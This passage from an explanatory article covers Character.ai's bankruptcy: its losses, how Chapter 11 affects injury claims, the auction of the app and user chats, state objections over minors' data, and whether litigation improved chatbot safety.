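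The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). KQED reports roughly 12 million monthly users, which works out to a loss of about 70 cents per user each month. Users were engaged, averaging about two hours a day according to the same filings, but most of them paid nothing. The company had to pay for computing every time a character replied, so the long conversations that worried parents also raised its costs.

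### What Chapter 11 does to claims

Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the company. A family with an unsettled claim must normally file it in the bankruptcy case and wait, or ask the judge for permission to continue in another court. The stay does not usually protect other defendants, such as Google or the founders.

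States have more freedom because an exception for government enforcement generally allows a case like Kentucky's to continue. A court can still set a penalty or order the company to change its conduct, but the state has to join the other creditors to collect the money.

Injured families are usually among the last creditors to be paid. Lenders with a claim on specific assets come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain debts with legal priority. In a hypothetical case where $15 million is left for ordinary creditors owed $60 million, each would receive 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim would get $1 million. Insurance can add to this, but the company's coverage is not public.

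The company also wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", in the words of its court-approved notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer gets the app without most of the seller's old debts, and creditors seek payment from the sale money instead. These terms raise the price, because few buyers would take on an unknown number of injury claims. But a parent who discovers next year that the app harmed a child in 2025 may find that the old company has no money and the new owner isn't responsible. The new owner would still be responsible for what the chatbots write after the sale.

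### The bids

Two buyers divided the company. Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that the app stop using its characters, offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. Disney also plans to hire most of the staff, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The deal leaves out the app and the users' chats.

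On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware only the day before, as the stalking horse for the app and the chats. A stalking horse is the bidder whose offer sets the minimum price at an auction. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash, would take on some of the company's debts and would receive $350,000 if another bidder won.

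Character Technologies asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose its investment strategy. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The cash equals about three months of the bankrupt company's losses. The cash and Disney's payment total $44.7 million, which is less than the debts Law360 reported and less than 5% of the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023.

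### The dispute over the chat histories

The chats come from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million that users had registered as belonging to minors. According to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), the data for sale included users' profiles, IP addresses, and conversations with "therapist" characters about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. It also included the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. A company needs some record of this kind to recognise a user in danger, but after a bankruptcy someone can buy that record.

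Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) includes Florida, where Setzer lived, and Kentucky. The attorneys general argued that state law prohibited the company from selling chats that users had written as minors or that contained sensitive information. They also wanted the app to keep the safeguards required by the new chatbot laws after the sale. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the old privacy policy or delete a user's data on request, and it did not prevent a resale.

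*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an earlier coalition had asked for nine conditions on any sale, but that the company's standard contract for bidders included none of them. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Smirks and Pangs deal also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users' further consent.

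Much of the legal argument concerns the company's privacy policy. The states quote the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer. Many privacy policies promise not to sell data but make an exception for a sale of the whole business, so both sides could be right about the text. Few of the teenagers who confided in a chatbot are likely to have read such an exception.

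Under a 2005 change to bankruptcy law, a company whose policy forbids such a transfer can make it only after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed to advise the judge and the judge considers whether the sale would break other laws. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an ombudsman in late October. Judge Shannon encouraged the appointment but did not require it, and the official's office appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November.

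After the auction, the company stated in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. It also denied that the deal was a sale of data, arguing that Smirks and Pangs would run the app and users would keep their characters and chat histories.

The concession protects current minors who gave their real age. It does not protect adults who discussed suicide with a "therapist", and it may not protect someone who used the app at 16 and has since turned 18, or a child who claimed to be an adult. The states' objection covers the last two groups because it concerns chats that people wrote as minors, rather than accounts that minors hold now.

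Removing chats would also leave in place the models the company trained on them. The states asked Judge Shannon to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. Jones supports their request by citing two earlier cases in which the FTC ordered a diet company and the maker of a photo app to destroy algorithms built from improperly obtained data. Garcia had asked for the same remedy in 2024, but her settlement left the request undecided. Nobody outside the company knows whether it trained its models on Setzer's conversations.

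Destroying the models would be the most thorough protection, but it would also lower the sale price, a drawback that Jones plays down. The models are part of what the buyer is paying for, and a lower price would leave less for creditors, possibly including injured families. A more practical order would let the app continue but bind the new owner to the old privacy promises, give users time to delete their chats and exclude anything written by a minor. Courts have used similar conditions before. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its buyer agreed to honour the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

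Judge Shannon had not ruled on either sale by 5 December 2026. He was due to hear both on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. If the Smirks and Pangs deal fails, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app.

### Whether liability changed the industry

Garcia's supporters can point to much that happened without a verdict. Investigations followed her lawsuit, the company closed open-ended chat to minors a year after she sued, and Adams swore that fear of litigation had put off investors. OpenAI moved even faster after the Raines sued. By late September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by its response and thought it was working urgently, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms in Wake of Suit* (2025). A lawsuit can affect a company long before a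 jury hears it because investors have to price in the chance of losing.

Sceptics can answer that Character Technologies was a poor business before anyone sued it. By Garcia's own estimate, subscriptions covered only a small part of its costs in early 2024. Google then hired away the founders, along with dozens of other employees according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company stopped building its own models, which had been much of its appeal to investors, and Futurism reported in 2025 that the company had always struggled to earn revenue. The settlement also gave other families no precedent to cite and, because its terms are secret, did not show other companies how much they might have to pay over a similar death.

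The sceptics have the better explanation of the bankruptcy. The company conceded that it could not have survived on its existing business, and that admission is more credible than its complaints about legal costs, since a failing company has good reason to blame outsiders. The litigation probably hastened the bankruptcy by making a rescue harder, but it is unclear by how much, because the company has not published how much of its monthly loss went to lawyers.

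Garcia's supporters have a stronger case on safety measures. The company lost some of its most devoted users by banning teenage chat, and a business short of money seems unlikely to have done that without legal pressure. But regulators, new laws and bad publicity were also pushing it to act, and the Singapore tests, run months after the settlement, suggest that the pressure did not fix the product.

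OpenAI and Google can lose a case and stay in business. The Raine and Gavalas lawsuits are therefore a better test of whether liability improves chatbot safety than the collapse of a company that was already losing money.
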